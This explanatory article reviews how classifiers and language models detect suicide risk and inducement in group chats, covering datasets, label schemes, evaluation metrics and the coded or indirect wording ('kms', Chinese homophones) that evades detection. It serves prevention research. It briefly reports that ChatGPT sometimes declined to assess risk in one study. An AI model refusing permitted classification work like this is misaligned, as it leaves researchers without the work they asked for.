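# Detecting Suicide Risk in Online Group Chats with Language Models, and the Problem of Indirect Wording

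## What is being detected, with what tools, and how success is measured

Suicide risk detection from text uses software to find messages whose writers may be thinking about suicide, planning it or close to attempting it. In group conversations, researchers also look for inducement, in which one person advises, encourages or pressures another towards suicide. The software is a text classifier, a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed list. The shortest list has two labels, risk and no risk. Longer lists grade the risk or separate thoughts of suicide from attempts.

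Researchers build and test such a program using messages that people have already labelled, and they count how often its labels match the human ones. The program therefore predicts how a trained reader would judge a message, which is different from predicting whether the writer will later attempt suicide. Most collections of labelled messages don't record later attempts.

### The scale of suicide, and why researchers look online

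The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. Suicide was the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29, and 73% of all suicides happened in low- and middle-income countries. The data pages of WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* department cite indications of more than 20 attempts for each adult who died by suicide. Deaths rose from 703,000 in 2019 to 727,000 in 2021, but the population also grew, and the age-standardised rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline at any hour, and many other countries have similar services.

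These totals are less certain than they look. WHO made estimates for 183 member states, but for 97 of them, which account for about 61% of suicides, it has to model the figure because death registration is too incomplete to use directly. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) separately estimates 746,000 suicide deaths for 2023.

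Clinicians have traditionally assessed suicide risk through interviews and questionnaires, which reach only the people who turn up. Many people describe their distress online, often anonymously, to strangers. In *Suicidal Ideation Detection*, a review now mainly of historical interest, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2019) saw this as a chance to identify people earlier and put them in touch with a social worker. They acknowledged that a meta-analysis had found statistical limits to using suicidal ideation (thoughts of, or wishes for, ending one's own life) as a screening tool, but argued that anyone who expresses such thoughts is in distress in any case. Reaching people in distress is a more modest reason for detecting ideation than forecasting deaths, and probably a sounder one.

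### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest tool is the lexicon, a list of words and phrases that people at risk tend to use. The program flags every message that contains one. Ji and colleagues give "suicide", "feel alone" and "depressed" as typical entries. Researchers can also derive the list from data, as Vioulès and colleagues did for Twitter with a measure called pointwise mutual information. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If a word appears in 1% of messages and annotators have marked 10% of messages as risky, the two would coincide by chance in 0.1% of messages. If they actually coincide in 0.4%, the ratio is 4, and the word's score is the logarithm of that ratio. Lexicons need little computation, and anyone can check why the program flagged a message. But simple matching ignores the rest of the sentence, so "kms" ("kill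 myself") counts the same after a lost video game as in a message of real despair, and the program misses any phrase that isn't on the list. Researchers partly made up for this with hand-built features, which are measured properties of a text such as word counts, grammar and emotional tone. A statistical classifier then learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature.

Smaller pretrained language models made most of those hand-built features unnecessary. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers hid words in a very large body of ordinary text and trained the network to predict them from the words on either side. The network turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its neighbours, so "tired" in "tired after the gym" gets different numbers from "tired" in "tired of everything". Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it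 further on labelled examples of the task. They add a small final layer that produces one score per label, and adjust the weights so that the correct label scores higher. The finished classifier runs on modest hardware, but it needs labelled messages for training, and what it learns from them may be shallow. Ji and colleagues warned that some neural models picked up statistical cues without any common sense about what the writer meant.

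Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can classify messages without extra training. In zero-shot prompting, a researcher writes an instruction that defines the labels, adds the message and asks for a label. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the instruction, without changing the model's weights. Researchers can also fine-tune a large model if its owner allows it, but this takes more computing power. Prompting is flexible, since changing the categories only means rewriting the instruction, but this flexibility also makes measurement harder. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording among the main unsolved problems, along with limited testing across cultures.

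Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2023) made an early, now dated, comparison of prompting with fine-tuning in *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media*. They used Reddit posts from users whom annotators had placed on a four-level scale from no risk to high risk. They fine-tuned ALBERT and DistilBERT, two smaller variants of BERT, on 561 of these users. They gave ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, either definitions of the risk levels alone or the definitions with eight examples, two for each level. ALBERT beat ChatGPT on a test set of 172 other users.

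Unlike BERT-type classifiers, ChatGPT sometimes replied that, as an AI, it could not assess the risk. Ghanadian and colleagues counted these replies separately. When they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, ChatGPT declined more often and was more accurate on the cases it did answer. The comparison was uneven because the BERT-type classifiers were trained on hundreds of labelled users, while ChatGPT was given at most eight examples. The test was also so small that each user could change the score by more than half a percentage point. The ranking is not a reliable guide to how the models of 2026 would compare.

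### From posts to chats

For most of the field's history, researchers classified either single public posts or all of one user's posts joined together. Much of this text came from Twitter, Reddit and the Chinese microblogging service Weibo. Posts suit the tools well because researchers can collect them in bulk, each has one author, and most make sense on their own.

Methods have changed faster than the texts they are used to analyze. Li and colleagues divide the measurement of psychological states into three periods: questionnaires before 2020, BERT-type models from 2020 to 2022, and large language models from 2023 on. The boundaries are rough, because entrants in a 2019 research competition on suicide risk were already using BERT.

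Researchers were slow to study chats. In their review, Ji and colleagues describe one early system for private chat rooms, which combined neural networks after decentralised training. It relied on coordinators in the rooms to label what users wrote, and they concede that this could work in very few places. Years later, most of the data still came from posts. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists nine typical datasets for suicide risk, and seven of them consist of posts. The other two are collections of chats from Telegram, a messaging app with large public groups. MentalRiskES, from 2024, is in Spanish and has 45,000 items in three classes, while SuiChat-CN is a Chinese benchmark. Wang and colleagues doubt that the Spanish material transfers directly to Chinese groups, because the language and culture differ.

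Group chats lack most of what makes posts convenient to classify. Messages are short, sometimes only a word or two. Several people write at once, so messages on different topics are interleaved, and a reply may concern something from much earlier in the day. A message that reads "same here" could answer a complaint about exams or another member's statement that they want to die, and it is impossible to tell which from the words alone. The classifier therefore needs some of the surrounding conversation, and its designers have to decide how much. Excerpts in SuiChat-CN average about 19 messages and between four and five participants.

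A post has one author, so a label on the post can also serve as a label on that person. A chat excerpt might contain one member in despair, another who is joking and a third who is egging somebody on, so a label for the whole excerpt is of little use unless it identifies which member it describes.

### How success is measured

Suppose a group chat contains 1,000 messages, and 20 of them show suicide risk. A classifier flags 30 messages, and 15 of those flags are correct. These invented numbers are enough to show how every common measure works.

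| | Shows risk | Does not show risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 965 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In an example where 20 of 1,000 messages show risk, a classifier flags 30 messages, 15 of them correctly. The base rate is the share of all messages that show risk, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that show risk, which is 15 of 30, or 50%, so half the alerts are false. Recall is the share of messages showing risk that the classifier flags, which is 15 of 20, or 75%, so it misses five.

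With a base rate that low, plain accuracy is close to useless. The classifier labels 980 of the 1,000 messages correctly (15 plus 965), which gives it the same 98% accuracy as a program that never flags anything.

Researchers therefore prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. Flagging all 1,000 messages would bring recall to 100%, but precision would fall to 2% and F1 to about 0.04. F1 also gives a missed message and a false alarm the same weight, even when one matters more than the other. Suppose the operators make the classifier more sensitive, so that it flags 60 messages, 18 of them correctly. Recall rises to 90%, precision drops to 30%, and F1 falls from 0.60 to 0.45. A crisis service with enough staff might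 still prefer the second setting, since it finds three more of the 20 messages that signal risk.

Papers with several categories usually report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. In the example, the "risk" label has an F1 of 0.60 and the "no risk" label has 0.99, so macro-F1 is 0.79. The easy majority label raises the average a good deal, and a reader who sees only the 0.79 would not guess that half the alerts are false. With more labels, the average can instead be misleadingly low. If there are six, a rare label on which the classifier does badly makes up a sixth of the score, however few messages it covers.

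Precision depends on the base rate. Across the nine datasets that Wang and colleagues compare, the share of items in the suicidal categories ranges from about 7% to 48%, depending on where researchers collected the text and how they selected it. Suicidal content is far rarer in ordinary conversation, so precision will be lower there than on a collection that is nearly half positive.

Results also depend on what a study counts as one item. Ghanadian and colleagues combined each person's posts and scored people, whereas Wang and colleagues score excerpts of conversation. Someone who writes ten worrying messages is one case in a count of people but may be ten in a count of messages, so an F1 of 0.70 in one study and 0.75 in another may not be comparable.

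All these measures take the human labels as the truth. To check how far the labellers agree with one another, researchers use kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. The correction matters because two people who each call nearly every message harmless will agree most of the time without having read a word. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The example also works with two annotators in place of the classifier and the truth. One marks 3% of the messages as risky, the other marks 2%, and they agree on 98% of all messages. If both had marked messages at random at those rates, they would agree on "risk" in 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006 of cases and on "no risk" in 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.9506, for a total of 0.9512. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would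 produce. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, so these annotators' agreement is only moderate even though they agree on 98% of messages. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels.

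## Ideation, attempt and inducement: the categories of risk

A classifier can detect only what its labels define. Many of the label lists that researchers use for suicide are based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview for assessing how far a person's suicidal thoughts and actions have gone. The scale describes only that person, which becomes a problem in group chats because a member's words may matter mainly for their effect on someone else.

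### The Columbia scale

Kelly Posner and colleagues published the first validation studies of the scale in 2011. It now exists in versions for more than 100 country-specific languages, according to the systematic review *Instruments to assess suicide risk*. Its designers wanted above all to separate suicidal ideation from suicidal behaviour. The questions about ideation, which *Caregiver-reported sleep problems and suicidality in autistic youth* (2026) gives in plain words, distinguish five levels:

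1. a wish to be dead
2. thoughts of suicide, with no particular method in mind
3. thoughts that include a method, but no plan and no intent to act
4. some intent to act, but no specific plan
5. intent to act, with a specific plan

Level 1 is passive ideation, in which the person would rather be dead but isn't thinking about ending their life. From level 2 upwards the ideation is active, because the person is thinking about ending their life. Someone who feels hopeless or worthless for months without wishing to be dead would answer no to all five questions, because low mood alone has no level.

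The interviewer then asks how intense the thoughts are: how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what stops the person from acting on them, and what the reasons for them are. Further sections cover suicidal behaviour and the physical harm that any attempt caused. Much of this depends on being able to ask questions, but a classifier has only what chat members write, and they rarely volunteer how long a thought lasted or what stopped them from acting on it.

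An act counts as a suicide attempt if it could have injured the person and they had at least some intent to die. It still counts if they had mixed feelings or weren't injured. *Love and Suicide* describes how interviewers distinguish attempts from other self-injury by asking whether the person meant to die or wanted to relieve stress, feel better or get sympathy.

Some acts stop short of an attempt. *Urgent Psychiatric Consultations for Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors in Italian Adolescents* calls an attempt "interrupted" if someone else or an outside event stops it before any harm, and "aborted" if the person stops on their own. Preparatory behaviour means getting ready for an imminent attempt. Whether to count preparation as an attempt is partly a matter of choice. *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*, a study of hospital records,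 used a broad definition that includes preparatory acts and a narrow one that excludes them.

### From the interview to six classes

Wang and colleagues adapted the Columbia scale for SuiChat-CN, their collection of excerpts from Chinese group chats. Each excerpt, or segment, contains a message with a signal word, meaning an entry in their lexicon. The label applies to the member who wrote that message. There are six classes:

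- **0, irrelevant** (35% of segments): nothing to do with depression, suicide or verbal aggression.
- **1, depression** (6%): persistent low mood, hopelessness or self-rejection, without suicidal thoughts.
- **2, ideation** (15%): a wish to die or thoughts of suicide, without a specific method or plan.
- **3, plan or method** (26%): a specific plan or method, with no sign that the person has begun to act.
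- **4, attempt** (6%): an attempt in progress or in the past, or concrete preparation for one.
- **5, inducement** (11%): encouraging or persuading others towards suicide, without expressing any risk of one's own.

Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) divided the same risks more finely in *PsyGUARD*, whose Chinese dataset, PsySUICIDE, has 11 categories. Wang and colleagues list PsySUICIDE as a collection of posts, although about three quarters of its 14,800 items come from mental health dialogues. The table matches the definitions as closely as their wording allows.

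| What the person expresses or does | Columbia scale | SuiChat-CN | PsySUICIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood, no wish to die | Not rated | 1 | Irrelevant |
| Wish to be dead | Ideation, level 1 | 2 | Passive ideation |
| Thoughts of suicide, no method | Ideation, level 2 | 2 | Active ideation |
| Method in mind, no intent to act | Ideation, level 3 | 3 | Active ideation or plan |
| Intent to act, no method or plan named | Ideation, level 4 | 2 | Active ideation |
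| Intent and a specific plan | Ideation, level 5 | 3 | Plan |
| Preparation | Behaviour | 4 | Preparatory act |
| Attempt | Behaviour | 4 | Attempt |
| Self-injury without intent to die | Separate category | No class of its own | Self-injury |
| Urging someone else towards suicide | Not rated | 5 | No class of its own |

Finer categories keep more of the Columbia distinctions, but some contain very few examples. Only 22 items in PsySUICIDE are labelled as preparatory acts. Qiu and colleagues put a tenth of their data in the test set, which leaves about two such items, so a score for that category means very little. Merging preparation with attempts, as Wang and colleagues do, is a reasonable response.

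Class 3 is harder to defend, because its name changes within the paper. It is suicidal behaviour in the main text, "methods" in the table of statistics, and a suicide plan in the Chinese instructions to the models. The Columbia scale treats these as different things. It uses "behaviour" for attempts and preparation, which Wang and colleagues put in class 4. Having a method in mind but no intent to use it is level 3 of ideation, and having a plan and the intent to carry it out is level 5.

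The instructions also differ between languages. The Chinese definition of class 3 covers anyone who mentions a specific method or plan, while the English one covers only plans. Under the English wording, a member who has a method in mind but no plan fits neither class 2, which excludes methods, nor class 3. The Chinese wording can reverse the order of severity, because a member who fully intends to act but names no method goes into class 2, below one who mentions a method without intending to use it.

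In one especially awkward example of class 3, the member whom Wang and colleagues mark as at risk passes on information about a method but says nothing about wanting to die. The message could harm other people in the group, but the label records it only as a sign of danger to its author.

Class 4 has no time limit, so an attempt from decades ago counts. It also has no clear test of intent. Wang and colleagues describe their examples for the class as prior or recent self-harm, and they provide no class for self-injury without intent to die, so such cases are likely to be counted as attempts.

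### What the priority rule does to inducement

A member may fit several classes at once, but SuiChat-CN allows one label per segment. Wang and colleagues therefore rank the classes and keep only the highest that applies:

attempt (4) > plan or method (3) > ideation (2) > depression (1) > inducement (5) > irrelevant (0)

Suppose a group member, Ana, writes that she doesn't want to live any more. A few messages later she tells Ben, another member who has been wavering, that he should stop putting it off. Her first message fits class 2 (ideation) and her second fits class 5 (inducement). Ideation outranks inducement, so the segment gets the label "ideation" and the pressure on Ben isn't recorded. Ben gets a label only if one of his own messages contains a signal word.

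The same thing would happen if Ana were not suicidal and had written only that everything feels hopeless. She would then fit class 1, depression, which also outranks inducement. The definition of class 5, inducement, has the same effect, because it covers only people who express no risk of their own.

The label is right about Ana, who does need help, but it is useless to anyone trying to protect Ben. A moderator who searched the labelled data for inducement would miss this conversation, and a model fine-tuned on that data would learn not to classify pressure from a despairing person as inducement. This pattern could be common, because Wang and colleagues collected their data from groups about suicide, where many members are in distress themselves. The labels don't record the overlap, so they can't be used to measure how common it is. The 11% of segments in class 5 is best read as covering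 only people who urge others on and show no distress of their own.

Keeping only the most severe category is normal in clinical work. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* classified emergency visits this way, using a ranking that ran from suicide death through attempt, preparation and ideation to self-injury without suicidal intent. Every category in that ranking describes the patient, so if a child has attempted suicide, leaving out the ideation loses little because the attempt already shows that the case is serious. But inducement describes what one person does to another. If a chat member is suicidal and is also pressuring someone else toward suicide, recording only that she is suicidal would leave out the inducement.

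The obvious remedy is to give Ana two labels. Qiu and colleagues allow more than one label per message, and 206 of their items have several. But they have no category for inducement. The nearest is aggression against others, which covers insults and threats. It would fit someone who shouts at Ben to die, but probably not someone who kindly tells him he would be better off dead.

SuiChat-CN has a related weakness, because its class 5, "suicide induction or verbal aggression", also includes verbal abuse. One of the three examples of the class is an exchange of insults in which nobody encourages suicide. The definition of class 5 given to the models doesn't mention abuse, but the definition of class 0 excludes it, so class 5 is the only class left for an ordinary insult. A model's accuracy on class 5 therefore partly measures how well it recognises insults. A model could do quite well on the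 class and still miss gently worded encouragement, which a frightened person might find more persuasive.

### Is the author at risk, or could the message harm a reader?

Most of these difficulties come from using one label to record both whether the author of a message is at risk and whether the message could push a reader towards suicide or self-harm. The two can differ, since a cry for help may come from someone in great danger without harming its readers, while someone who feels well can post material that endangers hundreds of readers.

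A person at risk needs contact and support, while the usual response to a dangerous message is to remove it. A system that looks only for at-risk authors will miss people who read harmful material but never write anything.

In *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth*, Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of US death investigations for 29,124 suicides among people aged 10 to 24. They treated disclosing one's own suicidality online and consuming content about self-harm or suicide as separate themes, and their language model found disclosure about four times as often. That ratio is weak evidence of which matters more, because investigators relied mostly on relatives and friends, who are more likely to know about a goodbye message than about what someone read alone. The records also cover only people who died, so they can't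 show how much either activity raises the risk.

Park, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, built a Korean benchmark around harm to readers. They collected 43,244 items from social media, question-and-answer pages, counselling forums and an online community, mostly by searching for keywords. GPT models sorted the material first, because only a small fraction of it was harmful and reading it all would have been distressing. Medical experts then labelled a selection without seeing the models' labels. The final benchmark has 452 items in five levels:

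- **Illegal:** actively encourages or assists suicide, a category based on Korean law.
- **Harmful:** legal, but clearly liable to cause suicide or self-harm among the general public.
- **Potentially harmful:** may trigger some readers while leaving others unaffected, or even helping them.
- **Harmless:** supports prevention or gives neutral information.
- **Unrelated:** has nothing to do with suicide.

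These definitions do not depend on the state of mind of the writer of a post. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, gives the example of a post about losing someone to suicide. The experts called it harmless because it neither promotes suicide nor describes harmful acts, although its writer might well be struggling. The largest level, "potentially harmful", has 163 items, and whether they are harmful depends on who reads them. Park and colleagues left out another 14 items that the experts could not classify because they concerned subcultures, such as games and comics, that none of the annotators understood.

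GPT-4 did best overall, with F1 scores (out of 100) of 66.46 for identifying illegal content and 77.09 for separating illegal and harmful content from everything else. The version that Park and colleagues tested dates from November 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Wang and colleagues tested much newer models, but with labels about the author, so their results don't show how newer models would do on the Korean benchmark. That benchmark may also have been somewhat easy for GPT-4, because GPT models had selected the posts the experts saw, and harmful posts that those models missed were less likely to be included.

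Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an even older model, increasingly detailed descriptions of the same five levels. With only the names of the levels, it scored a macro-F1 of 18.86. With full descriptions of the levels and their 25 subcategories, it scored 35.75, and its F1 for illegal content rose from 11.87 to 35.80. But adding only a one-sentence description of each level lowered recall for illegal content from 27% to 20%. Newer models may need less explanation, but no model can work out from the word "harmful" alone exactly what a particular group of Korean psychiatrists means by it.

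### Three hard cases

Suppose a member writes, "I tried to end my life nine years ago. I got help, and I'm glad I'm still here." A Columbia interview would record a lifetime attempt but no recent one. *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality* (2026), a study of young people in Nairobi, counted behaviour in the past three months and ideation in the past month as recent. SuiChat-CN doesn't separate recent from past behaviour, so this message belongs in class 4, a higher class than a message from someone who is making a plan tonight. It also counts as an attempt in PsySUICIDE, and the system that Qiu and colleagues propose would recommend a helpline and alert a counsellor.

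A past attempt is a reason for concern, and a counsellor might want to know about it, but it isn't an emergency. On the Korean scale, the message is probably harmless, and it may even help a reader who is going through something similar.

Wang and colleagues examined one model's errors and found that it often confused plans with attempts. They suggest that people who discuss their plans also tend to recount other people's attempts, which the model then attributes to the speaker.

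A proposal to die together is harder to classify because both the author and the reader are in danger. A member might write that they can't go on and ask whether anybody will go with them. Under the SuiChat-CN rules this is ideation, or class 3 if the member mentions a plan, and the label doesn't record the invitation, just as it didn't record Ana's pressure on Ben. Park and colleagues class such an invitation as illegal content, which captures the danger to whoever might accept. But they propose responding to illegal content by reporting it to the police and asking for the post to be removed, which includes no help for the author, who has just told a group of strangers that they want to die.

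The label for this kind of message can easily change with the wording. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate their benchmark into English, it turned one coded invitation to die together into an everyday request unrelated to suicide. Such errors probably help explain why GPT-4's F1 for illegal content, with no examples provided, fell from 64.80 on the Korean text to 39.85 on the translation.

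The last case is a warning: "Someone here keeps telling people to kms. Don't listen to him, and call a helpline if he messages you." The sender is trying to protect others and shows no sign of risk. A sensible annotator would choose class 0 in SuiChat-CN, but messages in that class must be completely unrelated to inducement, and this one is entirely about inducement. The English definition of class 5 adds to the confusion because it includes "advice" related to suicide, which also describes advice to call a helpline. The Chinese definition avoids this problem by specifying that the speaker encourages or glorifies suicide.

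The warning counts as harmless on the Korean scale. It would fall into a higher risk category if the author had pasted in the other member's messages in full, because readers would then see the same encouragement as in the original, even though the author meant well.

PsySUICIDE's category "exploration about suicide" includes messages from people worried about somebody else. Qiu and colleagues found that their best BERT-type classifier often misclassified messages in this category as suicidal ideation because it was too sensitive to particular words.

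## Indirect wording and what sets it apart from jokes and exaggeration

Lexicons miss people who talk about suicide without using any of the usual words, and they wrongly flag people who use those words daily without meaning them. The first group uses indirect wording, which conveys a suicidal meaning without naming death, suicide or self-harm. Indirect wording takes several forms, each requiring different knowledge from the reader, though researchers often treat it as one thing. The table also includes in-group jargon, which outsiders easily mistake for code.

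| Form | What the writer does | What the reader must know | Harmless or invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | Replaces a hard word with a softer one | The language, since most adults know the phrase | "Passed away" for "died" |
| Coded wording | Uses a substitute whose meaning a group shares | Its sound, its spelling or the group's custom | "gr8" for "great" |
| In-group jargon | Uses the group's everyday vocabulary, with no disguise | The group's custom | A sailor's "sheet", which is a rope |
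| Metaphor | Describes one thing in terms of another | The likeness, and the situation it refers to | "I've run out of road" |
| Implicit ideation | Never mentions death at all | The writer's history and situation | "No need to save me a seat next year" |

A euphemism can be clear, and it becomes a problem for detection only when it could also mean something else. Padmanathan, Biddle and colleagues (2019), in *Language use and suicide*, asked adults affected by suicide how acceptable they found various phrases, and received 2,719 responses. According to *Words Left Unspoken*, which draws on interviews with relatives of people who survived an attempt, the phrases that people affected by suicide prefer include "died by suicide" and "took their own life", which is gentle but unambiguous.

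Coded wording is harder to distinguish from jargon. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, a study of Chinese restaurant and shop reviews, count wording as coded only if the writer disguised the meaning on purpose. This excludes jargon and dialect, even when outsiders can't understand them. Two of the researchers labelled 7,744 reviews and agreed almost perfectly on which ones contained code (kappa 0.99). Most of their recurring disagreements were about whether an odd spelling was deliberate or just regional. In a chat about suicide, the writer's purpose is often impossible to guess. A member may type "kms" to get past a filter or just because it is short. It is more practical to count both uses as coded wording, because the group shares the meaning either way.

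Metaphor can be ambiguous even when the speaker is trying to be honest. In interviews for *On the margins of suicide*, young women talked about wanting to disappear, and two of them distinguished this from wanting to die. One said she would have come back if there had been a solution. It isn't obvious whether a wish to disappear counts as a wish to be dead on the Columbia scale, and an annotator who sees only a short message has to guess.

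Implicit ideation is the least visible form. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built 1,308 test cases of it for *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* They started from patterns of thought that psychologists associate with suicide risk, such as all-or-nothing thinking, in which anything short of perfection counts as total failure. They combined these patterns with hardships such as losing a job, and replaced open references to death with everyday images, such as staring at a blank screen. A language model then wrote the texts, and the researchers kept those that two annotators agreed were suicidal. These texts are much longer than most chat messages, and they may reflect a language model's typical portrayal of hidden despair better than the way people express it. All-or-nothing thinking is also not enough to identify suicidal ideation, because plenty of people think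 this way without being suicidal.

### How a reader recovers the meaning

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sort indirect expressions by how a writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it. They deliberately ignore the topic and the writer's motive. Their 11 classes overlap because one expression can use several mechanisms.

Some classes depend on form. In phonetic substitution, the writer changes the spelling but keeps the sound, so the reader can recover the word by saying it aloud. Orthographic transformation alters letters but leaves the word's shape recognisable. Formal compression shortens a phrase to its initials, as in "kms", or clips a word. Initials are harder to work out than a misspelling because the same letters can stand for many phrases, and the reader has to know which one the group means. Another class covers newly built words,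 such as "unalive", whose meaning a reader can work out from its parts.

Other classes depend on custom or inference. An ordinary word can gain a second meaning, as "lemon" has for a car that keeps breaking down. Readers can't work out this meaning from the fruit, so they must have learned it or seen the word used often enough to infer it. Semantic circumlocution covers euphemism, description in place of a name, and deliberate vagueness. Another class combines metaphor with metonymy, which refers to a thing through something associated with it. The remaining classes are ciphers, nicknames, emoji, and switches to another language or script.

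Firoozfar and colleagues tested the scheme on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Annotators marked 1,737 indirect expressions on various sensitive topics, and about 15% of these combined two or more mechanisms. Phonetic substitution was the most common class, appearing in 331 posts, compared with 135 for circumlocution. But the researchers found many of the posts by searching for terms listed in earlier studies, which favours known codes over new hints.

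The taxonomy suits codes and euphemisms better than implicit ideation, because annotators had to mark the shortest stretch of text that carried the hidden meaning, and sometimes no such stretch exists. In "No need to save me a seat next year", for example, every word has its ordinary sense. The writer may be thinking of suicide or may be moving to another city, and a reader can tell which only by knowing something about them.

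### Chinese homophones and abbreviations

Chinese makes sound-based substitution unusually easy. Each character stands for a syllable, and many characters share a pronunciation or differ only in tone, so a writer can replace one with another that sounds similar. Wan and colleagues give the example of *fēicháng* ("very"), which some reviewers write with characters pronounced *huīcháng*, literally "grey often". The phrase is nonsense, so a reader suspects a substitution and sounds it out.

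The intended word is harder to identify when its replacement also makes sense. The characters for "fried chicken", *chǎojī*, sound much like the word for "super", *chāojí*. In a restaurant review, either could be right, and only the rest of the sentence shows which one the writer meant.

Romanised abbreviations use pinyin, the standard way of spelling Mandarin in Latin letters. For *hǎochī* ("tasty", literally "good to eat"), a reviewer may write the character for *hǎo* followed by the letter "c". Many Chinese syllables begin with "c", but few make sense after "good" in a comment about a meal. A program that recognises the characters but uses neither pronunciation nor topic is unlikely to interpret either kind of substitution correctly.

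These tricks are rare in ordinary reviews. Wan and colleagues found them in 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews (0.35%). Suicide-related chats are different. Wang and colleagues' lexicon for SuiChat-CN contains 1,366 implicit signals and 2,142 explicit ones. Their division differs slightly from the one used here, because they count expressions of nihilism as explicit, even though a remark that life is pointless needn't mention death.

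### Alarming words without intent

A euphemism uses words milder than the meaning, while hyperbole uses stronger ones. Mild and strong wording can each occur with or without real intent, which gives four combinations. In this table, "real intent" includes any sincere suicidal thought, even without a plan.

| | Real intent | No intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit wording** | "I've been thinking about suicide again and it scares me." | "If he plays that song once more I'm going to die." |
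| **Indirect wording** | "You won't have to worry about me much longer." | "kms, I just called my teacher Mum." |

The bottom right cell, which is easy to forget, includes wording like "kms". The term is coded because it doesn't spell out its meaning, but people often use it as hyperbole.

Wang and colleagues describe two conversations in which the explicitness of the wording doesn't match the level of risk. In one, a member talks openly about dying and suicide, but a friend's reply makes clear that she has just lost a game. In the other, a member says only that he wants to "leave", but his other messages show that he has long found life meaningless. Psychologists rated the first member as low risk and the second as high risk.

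Young people very often use the language of suicide and self-harm as hyperbole. *I'm gonna KMS* (Ali, Qadir and colleagues, 2024) analysed private Instagram messages from 151 people aged 13 to 21 and found 2,019 exchanges with such language. In 1,417 of them (70%), nobody was describing a real experience of suicide or self-harm, and 1,209 of those were hyperbole. Frustration was the most common reason for exaggerating, often over something as minor as a slow website, while 68 of the exaggerations expressed joy. Only 50 exchanges were direct jokes about killing or harming oneself. The search terms included "die" and "kill", which brought in phrases such as "It's so hot, I'm dying!", so the share of hyperbole would probably be lower in a search for more specific words.

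Of the 151 participants, 98 had both serious exchanges and hyperbole or humour in their messages, while 40 had only hyperbole and humour. A person who says "kms" about homework may therefore mean it when they say it at two in the morning after a breakup, and their earlier use is a poor reason to ignore them.

A joking tone does not prove that someone is safe either. In *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, one relative recalled a man saying he would end his life if he hadn't achieved certain things by 25. His family shared a dark sense of humour and took it as a joke. Other men had made remarks such as "I can't do this anymore", which people commonly say about their jobs. Seven relatives remembered no talk of suicide or death, so analysing wording could not have helped in those cases.

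Ali and colleagues had only the messages, so "no intent" in their figures means that researchers saw none. Studies of people who died have the opposite weakness, because the people interviewed already know about the death. In *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims*, relatives and others close to the young people came to believe, in hindsight, that six girls had been quietly saying goodbye. They may well be right, but without similar interviews about young people who survived, there is no way to know how often the same remarks mean nothing.

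### Why people choose indirect words

Shame is one reason people talk about suicide indirectly. *Suicide communication events* (Owen, Belam and colleagues, 2012) examined 14 suicides through interviews with bereaved people and explained much of what they said in terms of "face", the standing that people try to keep in one another's eyes. Saying outright that you want to die threatens that standing and puts pressure on the listener. A hint or a joke lets both people carry on as if nothing serious had come up, but Owen and colleagues found that this often ended the conversation, and with it the chance of getting help. Listeners can be just as reluctant to speak plainly. Some of the relatives in *Words Left Unspoken* avoided the word "suicide" completely.

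Habit probably accounts for much of the use of "kms". The term appeared often in the messages that Ali and colleagues searched, while "unalive" didn't appear once. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* lists both among the slang and coded terms it had to add to its lexicon, and links such terms to avoiding detection by social media algorithms. People have less reason to worry about detection in private messages. The absence of "unalive" could also be due to timing, since the Instagram messages were collected between 2020 and mid-2022 and the term may have spread later.

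Shared vocabulary also shows who belongs. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* describes slang as a way to strengthen a group's identity, speed up acceptance and keep secrets. The same word can do all three at once, so it may not be possible to say whether it is a disguise or a sign of membership.

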